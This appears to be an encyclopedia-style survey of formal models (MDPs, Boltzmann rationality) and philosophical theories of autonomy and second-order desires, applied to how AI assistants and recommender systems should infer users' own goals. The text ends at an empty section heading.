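# Formal models of machine-learning systems that help people pursue their own goals and values

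## What it means to help a person with their own goals

People often act against goals that they would stand by if they stopped to think, such as when they watch videos for an hour past bedtime. A machine-learning system that serves such a person, whether an assistant that takes instructions or a recommender system (software that picks the next video or post), has to infer what the person wants from conflicting evidence. Researchers in AI, economics and philosophy have tried to describe this situation in formal models, which specify the person, the machine, and a criterion for when the machine has helped. The criterion is usually that the person's preferences are satisfied, and much of the dispute is about whether satisfying them amounts to helping people with their own goals.

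Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and so asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use the case to ask which of a person's preferences should have authority when those preferences change, but they do not say what the assistant should do.

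At least four things could guide the assistant, and a few invented details show how they could lead it to act differently. Suppose Alice orders a pizza most Fridays, but this Friday she asks for a burger and fries. The assistant also has a new test result, which Alice has not yet read, showing that salt harms her but fat does not.

| What the assistant serves | Evidence it uses | What it does on Friday |
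|---|---|---|
| What Alice usually does | Her past orders | Orders the pizza |
| What she asks for now | Tonight's request | Orders the burger and fries |
| What she asked for on reflection | Her earlier instruction | Refuses |
| What she would endorse with full information | Her earlier instruction, corrected by the test result | Tells her the result and offers an unsalted burger |

Each of the four targets is reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a similar but longer list and identifies problems with every entry except the last. An assistant that follows instructions literally can harm the person it serves, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. Following the intention behind the words works better, but intentions can be misinformed or irrational. Behaviour is easy to observe, but people behave badly for many reasons.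 The preferences a person would have if rational and informed avoid many of these errors, but somebody has to design the "corrective lens" used to identify them. Gabriel then adds two targets that go beyond Alice's own point of view: her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her, and values, meaning what the assistant morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. He favours values, partly because principles can combine the other targets and take account of other people's claims.

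Alice's two requests are also ambiguous, because she could use the same words whether she is tempted or has learned something new. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) separates two kinds of people who foresee that they may later choose differently. Those who expect temptation want to bind themselves, for instance by keeping no junk food at home, and will even pay for the restriction. Those who expect to learn something new want to stay flexible, because they do better when they can adjust. Refusing Alice's request on Friday helps her if she is tempted, but not if her doctor called that morning with good news.

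### Preferences, goals and preferences about preferences

A preference is a person's comparison between options, such as Alice preferring salad to a burger. *Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this from the claim that salad *is* better, which doesn't refer to Alice, and from the claim that she likes salad, which doesn't compare it with a burger. Economists commonly add two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if the person ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, they also rank X at least as high as Z.

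A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. On the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for Alice if she ever picks X when Y is on offer. A *stated preference* is one that she reports when asked. Some philosophers treat such a report as one more piece of behaviour, like a purchase, while others treat it as testimony from the only person with direct access to her mind. Alice's two requests are both stated preferences, and they are incompatible, so the distinction between stated and revealed preferences cannot settle her case.

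If anything separates the requests, it is reflection. An *endorsed goal* is one that the person stands by on reflection, whether or not they act on it. Alice's first request is decent evidence of an endorsed goal, but not proof, because she might have made it in a panic after a bad appointment and dropped it after thinking properly about the life she wanted.

A *second-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. The encyclopedia's example is the addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Ashton and Franklin (2022), who use the term "meta-preference", sort the possibilities into a two-by-two table: a liking that you are glad to have is a righteous pleasure, a liking that you would rather be without is a guilty one, and hatreds divide the same way. If Alice enjoys burgers and wishes she didn't, burgers are her guilty pleasure. (Harry Frankfurt made wants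 about wants the centre of an account of free will in 1971.)

Recommended content can change what people like, and some of those changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin argue that analysing what caused a change will not distinguish the welcome ones from the manipulative ones, so the system has to learn the user's second-order preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds that recommender systems cannot learn these from behavioural data at all, and that a better system would almost certainly have to ask. Its example, taken from the philosophers Schuster and Lazar, is a person who keeps clicking on celebrity gossip but would rather not be the sort of person who does. The claim about behavioural data seems right for clicks but too strong for behaviour in general, because people who pay to have an option taken away reveal a good deal about which of their wants they trust.

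Much of the technical literature ignores these distinctions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for whatever the machine should serve. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes the three. Values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental, goals are often strategies for pursuing a value, and preferences depend on how the person currently understands the options. Alice might value being fit enough to play with her children, adopt the goal of giving up fast food, and prefer the salad. The test result in the invented version of her story would change the preference and perhaps the goal, but not the value.

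### Preference satisfaction as a standard

Under the standard of preference satisfaction, a person is better off the more their preferences come true, and a system helps by making them come true. Economists adopted this standard because of a measurement problem. Earlier economists had assumed that people pursue pleasure and prefer whatever gives them more of it. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not fully follow him, and today they mostly take preferences to be real mental evaluations. Economists still tend to infer those preferences from people's choices.

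The standard also has a moral attraction. It leaves the judgement of what is good for Alice to Alice, and so avoids paternalism.

Engineers inherited a mathematical way to represent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can represent them. A computer can then maximise that number. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the "preferentist" approach and find it in most current methods, including those that train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Designers of recommender systems often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. Gabriel lists the practical advantages of revealed preference: the data are available, the system can react in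 real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

Few people now defend revealed preferences as a standard without qualification. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre, on an article by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, objects that watching people choose cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted down to what they can get; Gabriel cites Amartya Sen on people who have become reconciled to deprivation. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes preference satisfaction as the dominant justification for recommender systems and denies that they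 have a coherent normative foundation.

Sen also pointed out that people's choices reflect their commitments, their politics and their concern for others as well as their own welfare. This makes it hard to see how one concept of preference could both explain people's choices and measure their welfare. Alice may order the burger because her son is visiting and she wants to eat what he eats. If "preference" covers everything that moves her to choose, satisfying it need not make her better off, but a definition limited to what makes her better off would no longer explain her choices.

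The standard fix is to count only the preferences a person would have after deliberating carefully and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This is close to the fourth row of the table. Those preferences are hard to work out, however, and information and good reasoning may not be enough, because, as Gabriel notes following Hume, they are compatible with any aim, including self-destructive ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes in what people value come from drift, or from deliberately taking up a new way of life. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information cannot decide between them.

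Researchers can measure the gap between goals and preferences without resolving any of this if they stipulate both. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a study of language models, includes a scoring guide that does so. The scorer receives a user's long-term goal, an immediate preference that conflicts with it, and the model's first answer, and then judges whether later answers have shifted towards the preference, for instance by playing down what the goal requires or by agreeing that the user can have both. An assistant that ordered Alice's burger would fail. However, the guide assumes that the goal outranks the preference, which Friday's Alice disputes.

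### The formal vocabulary

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or step a number for how good it is. Alice's might assign 2 to the evening she eats a burger and −1 to each of the three days she then feels ill. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each situation. One example is "refuse fast food unless Alice has seen her doctor this week".

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these together. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward over $H$ steps:

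$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

In Alice's MDP, the state includes her health, the actions are ordering and refusing, and the transitions describe how a burger affects her by morning. If rewards are summed over Friday alone, ordering scores 2 and refusing scores 0. If the sum runs to Monday, the burger totals −1 and refusing is better. An MDP can therefore account for delayed harm. But it has only one reward function, and the Alice who gave the instruction might assign different rewards from the Alice who wants to cancel it. Carroll and colleagues devised the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, to allow for this. The state also has to contain a record of Alice's first request. Otherwise, the reward for refusing tonight can't easily depend on what she said a month ago, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make about promises generally.

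*Bayesian inference* is the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence: multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. To apply it to choices, a machine needs a hypothesis about how people choose. The most common one in machine learning is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which people usually pick the better option and sometimes slip:

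$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $c$ is a choice, $U$ is its utility to the person, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option; at $\beta = 0$ the choice is random.

Suppose that after Alice's first request the assistant gives 90% to "she prefers healthy food" and 10% to "she prefers fast food". Let the preferred meal be worth 1 and the other 0, with $\beta = 1$. A person who prefers fast food then orders it 73% of the time, and a person who prefers healthy food orders it by mistake 27% of the time. One fast-food order raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 10% to 23%, a second order raises it to 45%, and a third to 69%. Three lapses have now outweighed a considered request. If that conclusion is wrong, the problem is the list of hypotheses, since the arithmetic is correct. A third hypothesis, "she values healthy food and gives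 in to temptation 73% of the time", predicts her orders exactly as well as "she prefers fast food" does, so further orders cannot change the relative probability of those two.

### Three questions

A machine cannot determine which goals count as Alice's just by collecting more data. Gabriel explains this with the distinction between facts and values: what people do and believe does not settle what anyone ought to do, since people can be mistaken. Somebody has to decide whether a want has authority because Alice reflected on it, because she was well informed, or because it is her most recent.

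Another question is how a machine could learn those goals once someone has defined them. The three fast-food orders show why watching a person may not be enough, and Alice's two requests show that asking also has problems.

The last question is what the machine may do when Alice acts against her own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose starting from the ideal of a good assistant, who understands that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but also respects the person's autonomy and does not manipulate them. These demands conflict on Friday night. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of how to do it. A human assistant would probably remind Alice of what she had said and ask whether anything had changed, rather than order at once or flatly refuse. This is sensible because her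 answer might separate temptation from new information, although if she is tempted, she has a reason to say that something has changed even if nothing has.

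## Philosophical arguments about which goals are a person's own

When an assistant asks a wavering user whether anything has changed, it has to decide how much weight to give the answer. That depends on which of the user's wants are the user's own. Philosophers took up this question mainly to explain what it is to act freely or to govern oneself, and many of the theories below predate recommender systems.

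### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. "I want to want the drug" can mean two things. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to feel the craving but does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly put the drug out of his own reach first. A person who also wants the craving to make him act has a *second-order volition*, which the doctor lacks. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually produces the action, so only second-order volitions concern what someone wants his will to be.

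He then imagines three addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of to resist the craving, but he always fails. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may be clever about getting the drug, but he never considers which desire should win. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to bring the craving back if it faded.

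The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton all take the drug, so a record of what they consume looks the same for each. They differ in how they respond to the craving. The unwilling addict struggles against it, the willing addict would revive it if it faded, and the wanton does neither. This evidence is incomplete because the willing addict's craving never fades, so nobody sees him revive it.

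Frankfurt concludes that the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. The willing addict takes it freely, even though he could not have stopped, because his craving is also the desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt sets no standard of quality for these preferences about which desires to act on. A person may form them without serious thought, and they need not be moral. This makes the theory easy to apply, but it also gives an assistant following it no reason to hesitate when the willing addict asks for help getting more of the drug.

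### The regress

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked in reply why a person can't be a wanton about his second-order volitions. These volitions are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them a special claim to be the person's own. Suppose a composer wants her desire to work to override her desire for company, but would also like to be someone who drops her work when a friend calls. Both wishes are second-order. If she needs a third-order wish to determine which of them is her own, she will need a fourth-order wish to determine whether the third is.

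Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, separates two problems here. The first is a regress, in which each endorsement seems to need another behind it. The second concerns authority. Even if the series ends, it remains unclear why the want at the top should count as the person's own any more than the wants below it. A rule against going beyond second-order wants would end the regress, but it would not explain why those wants have more authority than first-order ones.

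Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps fatigue stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson found this either arbitrary or self-defeating. If "decisive" means only that the person refuses to go further, the refusal proves nothing. If the commitment itself settles which desires are the person's own, then people could commit themselves directly to courses of action, and the hierarchy of desires would be superfluous, or at least secondary.

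Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), with an analogy that Peeters describes. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check, and so on without end. But stopping is not arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a later one to differ. Similarly, a person who has reflected, finds no conflict left and decides in favour of a desire has a reason to stop there, and the decision makes that desire fully his. The rival desire may persist, but it now conflicts with the person himself.

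The analogy with checking a sum answers the charge of arbitrariness better than it explains why a decision has the authority to make a desire one's own. Checking a sum doesn't make its answer right, but Frankfurt holds that deciding does make a desire the person's own. A person can also fail to stand behind a decision. J. David Velleman, in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), describes a man who meets an old friend, becomes heated over a small disagreement, and parts from him in anger. The man realises only afterwards that old grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship. He made that decision in some sense, but he took no conscious part in it. If such a decision needs a further decision to make it his, the regress starts again.

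In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt replaced deciding with *satisfaction*, a state of the whole mind in which the person has no tendency to change how things stand. Satisfaction requires no belief, feeling or intention. It is an absence of restlessness rather than another attitude, so nothing further has to endorse it, and the regress stops. But satisfaction does much less to explain a desire's authority. Velleman pointed out that depressed people may also have no tendency to change anything, and the same may be true of bored people. Peeters adds that satisfaction looks uncomfortably like the wanton's indifference. Frankfurt answered that the absence has to come about through some reflection on oneself, but if that means forming an attitude towards one's desires, the regress threatens again.

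The difficulty persists in Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005). There he argues that people make an attitude their own when they accept it, whether gladly or in weary resignation. A man might give up fighting his habit of watching videos until two in the morning and stop minding it, without approving of it. By this standard, the habit would now be his own, and a system that went along with it would be serving him.

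The same lectures contain a more demanding idea, *caring*. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and takes steps to refresh the desire if it fades. Someone who idly flicks a crumb off the table wants to flick it, but would not mind if that desire disappeared. The video watcher would do nothing to preserve his late-night urge, so caring separates his habit from his goals, which acceptance alone does not do. A designer could ask users whether they would be sorry to stop wanting something.

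Frankfurt also thinks that a person who rejects a desire should give it no weight at all. He imagines a father who has a sudden, inexplicable impulse to shoot the son he loves. Frankfurt finds it preposterous to say that the father has a weak reason to fire, which his stronger reasons outweigh. The father has to decide what to do about the impulse, but it gives him no reason to act on it. Many formal models would give such an impulse a small positive weight in a sum. If Frankfurt is right, it is a mistake to give some desires any positive weight.

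Some philosophers doubt that it is healthy to disown parts of oneself. Peeters reports that Velleman uses the example of Freud's Rat Man, a patient who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the patient became ill from trying to disown the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends, and not from the ambivalence itself. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, which identification does not require. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* similarly objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness treats ambivalence as a defect of character, when people often learn and change through it. Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, allow the more modest view that identification comes in degrees. This view suits a person with conflicting desires, and it also suits a machine that works with probabilities better than a list of disowned desires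 would.

### Values and policies

Watson's own theory rests on a difference between wanting something and valuing it. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Each wants something but sees no good in it. People can also value what they want, but want it more strongly than its value warrants. Watson calls the considerations that produce a person's judgements about what is best to do the *valuational system*, and the considerations that lead the person to act the *motivational system*. People are free to the extent that the two coincide. A person's values are the principles and ends that the person, when calm and not self-deceived, would say make for a good and defensible life.

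Watson's distinction does not set reason against appetite, since many people value eating and sex, and would count it a loss if tasteless capsules replaced dinner. For Watson, whether a desire expresses a value depends on its source rather than its content. A single desire to eat, for example, can come from hunger, from a concern for nourishment and from pleasure. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may dread it while seeing no reason to stay married, and Watson does not count that dread as a value any more than hunger. Desires can also affect judgement, so that a person considers something worthwhile only while he craves it. A machine that asks users what they value during a craving will therefore collect some answers that they would reject before and after it.

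Watson allows rejected desires one kind of influence. An unsatisfied desire can cause suffering or interfere with other ends, which gives a person a reason to get rid of it. The person can do this by satisfying the desire or by taking a cold shower. An assistant that noticed a craving could therefore help the person get rid of it without satisfying it or treating it as a goal.

The composer in Watson's version asks which course of action is most worth pursuing. Her answer is already her own judgement, with no higher desire behind it, so the regress seems to stop there. She can reject any particular value, but only by relying on others, and if she set them all aside at once she would have no standpoint from which to judge. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values, because he gives no criteria for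 deciding that someone's considered values are rational. The objection succeeds if values have to be justified in order to be a person's own. But if the question is only whose values they are, a person still holds them even when they can give no further defence of them.

A more serious gap seems to be that people sometimes deliberately do something they do not judge best, and do not regret it. Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that a person may fully embrace such an action. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister begins with the example of deliberately eating a Twinkie and argues that theories of autonomy fail to distinguish two kinds of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy. An assistant that treated every departure from a user's stated values as weakness would be wrong about some of these people.

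Michael Bratman's alternative is based on plans. In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he describes a *self-governing policy* as a standing commitment about how to treat a desire when deciding what to do. A man with a bad temper might have a policy of giving his desire for revenge no weight. He still feels the desire, and he need not have decided what makes a life good. Bratman thinks policies have authority because they connect the person who adopted them with the later person who carries them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on this view, agents persist through time, and plans help to make them more than a sequence of mental states.

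Someone could still ask what makes a policy the person's own. Bratman borrows Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction here but gives it a smaller role. The person must be satisfied with the policy, roughly in the sense that none of her other policies conflicts with it. Depression can produce this kind of satisfaction, but the policy's authority no longer has to come from satisfaction. It comes from the policy's role in organising her life over time. This seems the best answer to the regress, because it ends the series and gives a reason for ending it there. One weakness is that people can keep following a policy after it has lost its purpose. A man may keep up the routine of a career that he stopped believing in years ago. People do at least give instructions in the form of policies, such as "No news after ten at night".

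### Where the endorsement came from

None of these accounts depends on how the person acquired the higher-order desires, values or policies in question. Frankfurt defends this openly, arguing that what counts is a person's present effort to manage himself, "and not the story of how we came to be in the situation". In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He holds that both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, and he does not treat the manipulation as cancelling the addict's endorsement.

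A recommender system can influence what its users want, so it matters whether a desire's origin affects whether it is a person's own. When Watson introduced Frankfurt's essay in 1982, he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to be content with their lives, might not have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He added that the point applied equally to his own theory. Alfred Mele strengthened the objection with an example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an extremely industrious philosopher by her own choice. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until their dean has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values overnight, without Beth's knowledge. The next morning, the two women are alike in every respect that Frankfurt, Watson or Bratman would examine. If Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's is not, the difference must lie in how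 they acquired it.

Circumstances can change what a person wants without anyone intending it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has what Elster calls an adaptive preference in a strict sense, because its preference changed without its awareness and did so because the grapes were out of reach. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit what they can have, as Stoics do. Character planning can leave a person just as content, with wants that are more plausibly her own. Elster also proposes that if a person wants something while free to have it and equally free to do without it, then necessity did not produce the want.

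Elster expects a "sour grapes" preference, which comes from resignation to a missing option, to reverse when that option becomes available, while a preference based on experience should persist. A recommender system could test for this by offering more options and observing whether the user's preferences change, but the test can give the wrong result. For example, a drinker might move to a town without bars to stop wanting alcohol, and succeed. If a bar then opens next door and his craving returns, the test would classify his sobriety as sour grapes, even though he chose it on reflection. Classifying it correctly would require knowing why he moved.

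John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) turns this concern with origins into a general condition. A desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth fails this condition, assuming she would have objected to the dean's plan. A woman who gradually comes to like opera because her friends keep taking her probably meets it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* agrees that nobody creates values from nothing, and that a person needs only to be able to assess them critically.

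The problem with Christman's condition is the phrase "would not have resisted". A thorough enough influence also changes the values by which the person judges it in retrospect, so she may approve of the whole process. Christman's requirement about self-reflection rules out crude cases, such as an education that deprives pupils of the ability to question what they learn. It is less effective against an influence that leaves reflection intact but gradually shifts its starting point. His condition is still more useful to a designer than Elster's in one respect, because it suggests asking users, before any change, whether they would object to being changed in this way.

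### When the impulse is wiser

All these writers assume that when reflection and impulse conflict, reflection has the better claim. Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) argues against this with the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck has helped Jim escape from slavery, but he believes, as everyone taught him, that this is stealing and that he ought to turn Jim in. He resolves to do it, finds when the chance comes that he can't, and concludes that he is weak and wicked. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise. During their weeks on the river, he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he acts on that perception, though he never turns it into a principle.

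Huck holds his judgement calmly and would defend it, so an assistant whose job was to help him keep his considered commitments would have reminded him to hand Jim over.

A defender of Watson might reply that Huck's case shows an impulse can be morally *better* than a judgement, which does not make the impulse more his own. Another of Arpaly's cases, from *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), partly answers this objection. Emily has always thought that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, she becomes restless and sad, for reasons that would persuade her to leave if she put them together, but she never does. She quits on an impulse and thinks herself irrational, and only later sees that she was right by her own standards. Her restlessness reflected her goals better than her deliberation did. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have argued that an action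 belongs to a person to the extent that it comes from deep and well-integrated attitudes, whether or not the person endorses them.

These cases show that a person's reflective judgement about themselves can be wrong. They give no reason to think that it usually is, and most people who abandon a diet are not in Emily's position. An assistant would have difficulty telling Emily's restlessness from a dieter's hunger, because both show up as repeated departures from a stated plan. It would have to work out what the impulse responds to, and in Huck's case it would also need some moral understanding of its own.

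### What a better-informed self would want

If actual reflection is fallible, one remedy is to appeal to improved reflection. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus has no use for water himself, but he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

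In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Michael Smith argues that a person should do what their fully rational self would advise someone in their state to do, rather than what that self would do. He uses Watson's example of a defeated squash player. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he is so angry that if he got that close, he would hit the winner with his racquet, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, the ideal plan for a person with perfect self-control can be a bad plan for someone who lacks it, so an assistant needs to know which kind of person it is helping.

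Frankfurt thought he could amend his own theory in this way, so that what is important to people would depend on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that "properly acquainted" makes sense for anything as large as a life.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) asks how the ideal adviser learns what each possible life is like. Descriptions are not enough, so the adviser must experience the lives. If he goes through them one after another, the earlier ones affect how he experiences the later ones. Some lives also depend on ignorance. For example, an adviser who remembers other lives cannot experience life as an Amish person who has never known anything else. If he forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories together, nothing guarantees that he would judge the lives sanely.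 Sobel adds that the adviser might view an ordinary human life as most people view life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person he advises would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati questions whether a fully informed version of a person would have the authority to advise her. A person's traits affect what she can notice and appreciate, so no single point of view takes in everything she could become. An adviser who somehow achieved such a view would have changed so much that she might recognise little beyond their shared history, and she could fairly ask why the adviser's preferences should matter to her.

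These objections are stronger when the correction is larger. Lonnie needs only one fact about his own body. He can learn it, change his mind and remain recognisably Lonnie, and nobody needs to simulate him. The objections are much stronger against a system that predicts which career or religion its user would choose with full information. When the correction is small, an assistant can also tell the person the fact and see what she then wants, which is better evidence than a prediction of her reaction.

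### Choices that change the chooser

A person cannot always tell beforehand how she will value the outcome of a choice. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it and that no human could understand it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like before having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about. Having a first child can be both. A woman deciding whether to have one cannot assign a value to the outcome, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her. Even if she could, she would not know whether to use her present preferences or those she would have as a parent.

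A person deciding whether to have a child could learn from surveys how parents, on average, report feeling. Paul objects that someone who decided on this evidence alone would be ignoring her own point of view on an intimate matter, and that the parents' answers reflect preferences that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests choosing instead based on whether one wants to discover who one will become.

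Choices that change a person's values, such as whether to have a child, are a harder problem than temptation for the view that a person's own goals are the ones they endorse on reflection. A tempted person usually regrets giving in. A new mother may wholeheartedly endorse her life, but she might have endorsed a childless life just as firmly. Because each choice shapes the values she later judges it by, an assistant cannot treat her later approval as proof that it advised her well. The defensible course is to inform her and leave the choice with her.

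### Holding people to what they said

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, which they do when he begs. A *Ulysses contract* is an earlier instruction to ignore a later one. Some people with bipolar disorder write such instructions, asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse treatment.

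Gerald Dworkin's standard analysis of paternalism has three parts: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. The sailors keep Ulysses tied to the mast for his own good, so whether they act paternalistically depends on whether he consents. He consented when he ordered them to tie him up, but he withdrew that consent when he ordered them to release him, so the first order alone does not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that agents cannot avoid treating their own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even when they judge that they should follow someone else's advice. Ulysses had that authority when he gave the first order, and it is not obvious that he had lost it by the time he gave the second.

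One reason to follow Ulysses's earlier order to keep him tied to the mast is that the Sirens' song has destroyed his capacity to judge. Mania can have a similar effect. Joel Feinberg called interference in such cases soft paternalism, since it only prevents conduct that is not voluntary. But very few users of an assistant are in this state. A woman who wants to cancel her own spending limit late at night can reason perfectly well and may simply want to buy a pair of shoes.

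Watson's remark about desires that colour judgement gives a second reason, which applies even if Ulysses is not incapacitated. Before he heard the song, Ulysses condemned the wish to leap overboard, and he will condemn it again once the ship has passed. He changes his mind only while he hears the song. He also predicted the words he would use, so his begging is no evidence that he has learned anything.

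In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He fears that his ideals, which he considers essential to who he is, will fade. He therefore signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to do so. He is neither ill nor drunk, and his change of mind is not temporary. On Watson's theory his values have changed, and on Bratman's he has given up his earlier policy, so both theories seem to favour what he wants now. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound by her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. If she refuses, she may be keeping that promise, but it is hard to say that she is helping her present husband pursue his own goals.

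The degree of interference also matters. Alice's assistant has instructions to refuse her requests for fast food, but she can still use the restaurant's own app. The refusal is closer to a friend declining to drive her to the restaurant than to someone physically restraining her. If the assistant controlled her bank account, the same refusal would need a much stronger justification. John Stuart Mill held that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because the contract ends the freedom that made it binding. A self-binding instruction that a person has no way to escape has a little of the same defect.

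This favours contracts that their author can cancel, but only after a delay. Suppose the woman with the spending limit set it so that any change takes effect the next day. If she wants the shoes because of the time of day, she will often no longer want them by then. If she has lost her coat and needs another, the delay leaves her cold for one day. The assistant does not have to guess which is true, and she agreed to the rule when neither was. An assistant that introduced the delay on its own, for her own good, would be acting paternalistically even if the delay worked equally well.

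For an assistant whose user asks it to set aside an earlier instruction, the theories point to different evidence:

| Account | What the assistant looks for | A case that misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's 1971 essay | Which desire the user wants to act on | The composer with two conflicting second-order volitions |
| Frankfurt on caring | Whether the user would be sorry to lose the desire | A willing addict whom somebody else created |
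| Watson | What the user defends in a cool moment | Huck, who calmly defends slavery |
| Bratman | Standing policies that fit the user's other policies | A routine that has outlived its purpose |
| Elster | Whether the want formed unnoticed because the alternative was out of reach | A drinker whose craving returns with the bar |
| Christman | Whether the user would have resisted the influence behind the want | An influence that also changed the user's standards |
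| Arpaly | What the impulse responds to | Ordinary hunger that resembles Emily's restlessness |
| Railton and Smith | What a better-informed version of the user would advise | A choice between whole lives |
| Paul | Whether the user wants to find out who she would become | Later contentment that the choice itself produced |

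## Decision theory for people in conflict with themselves

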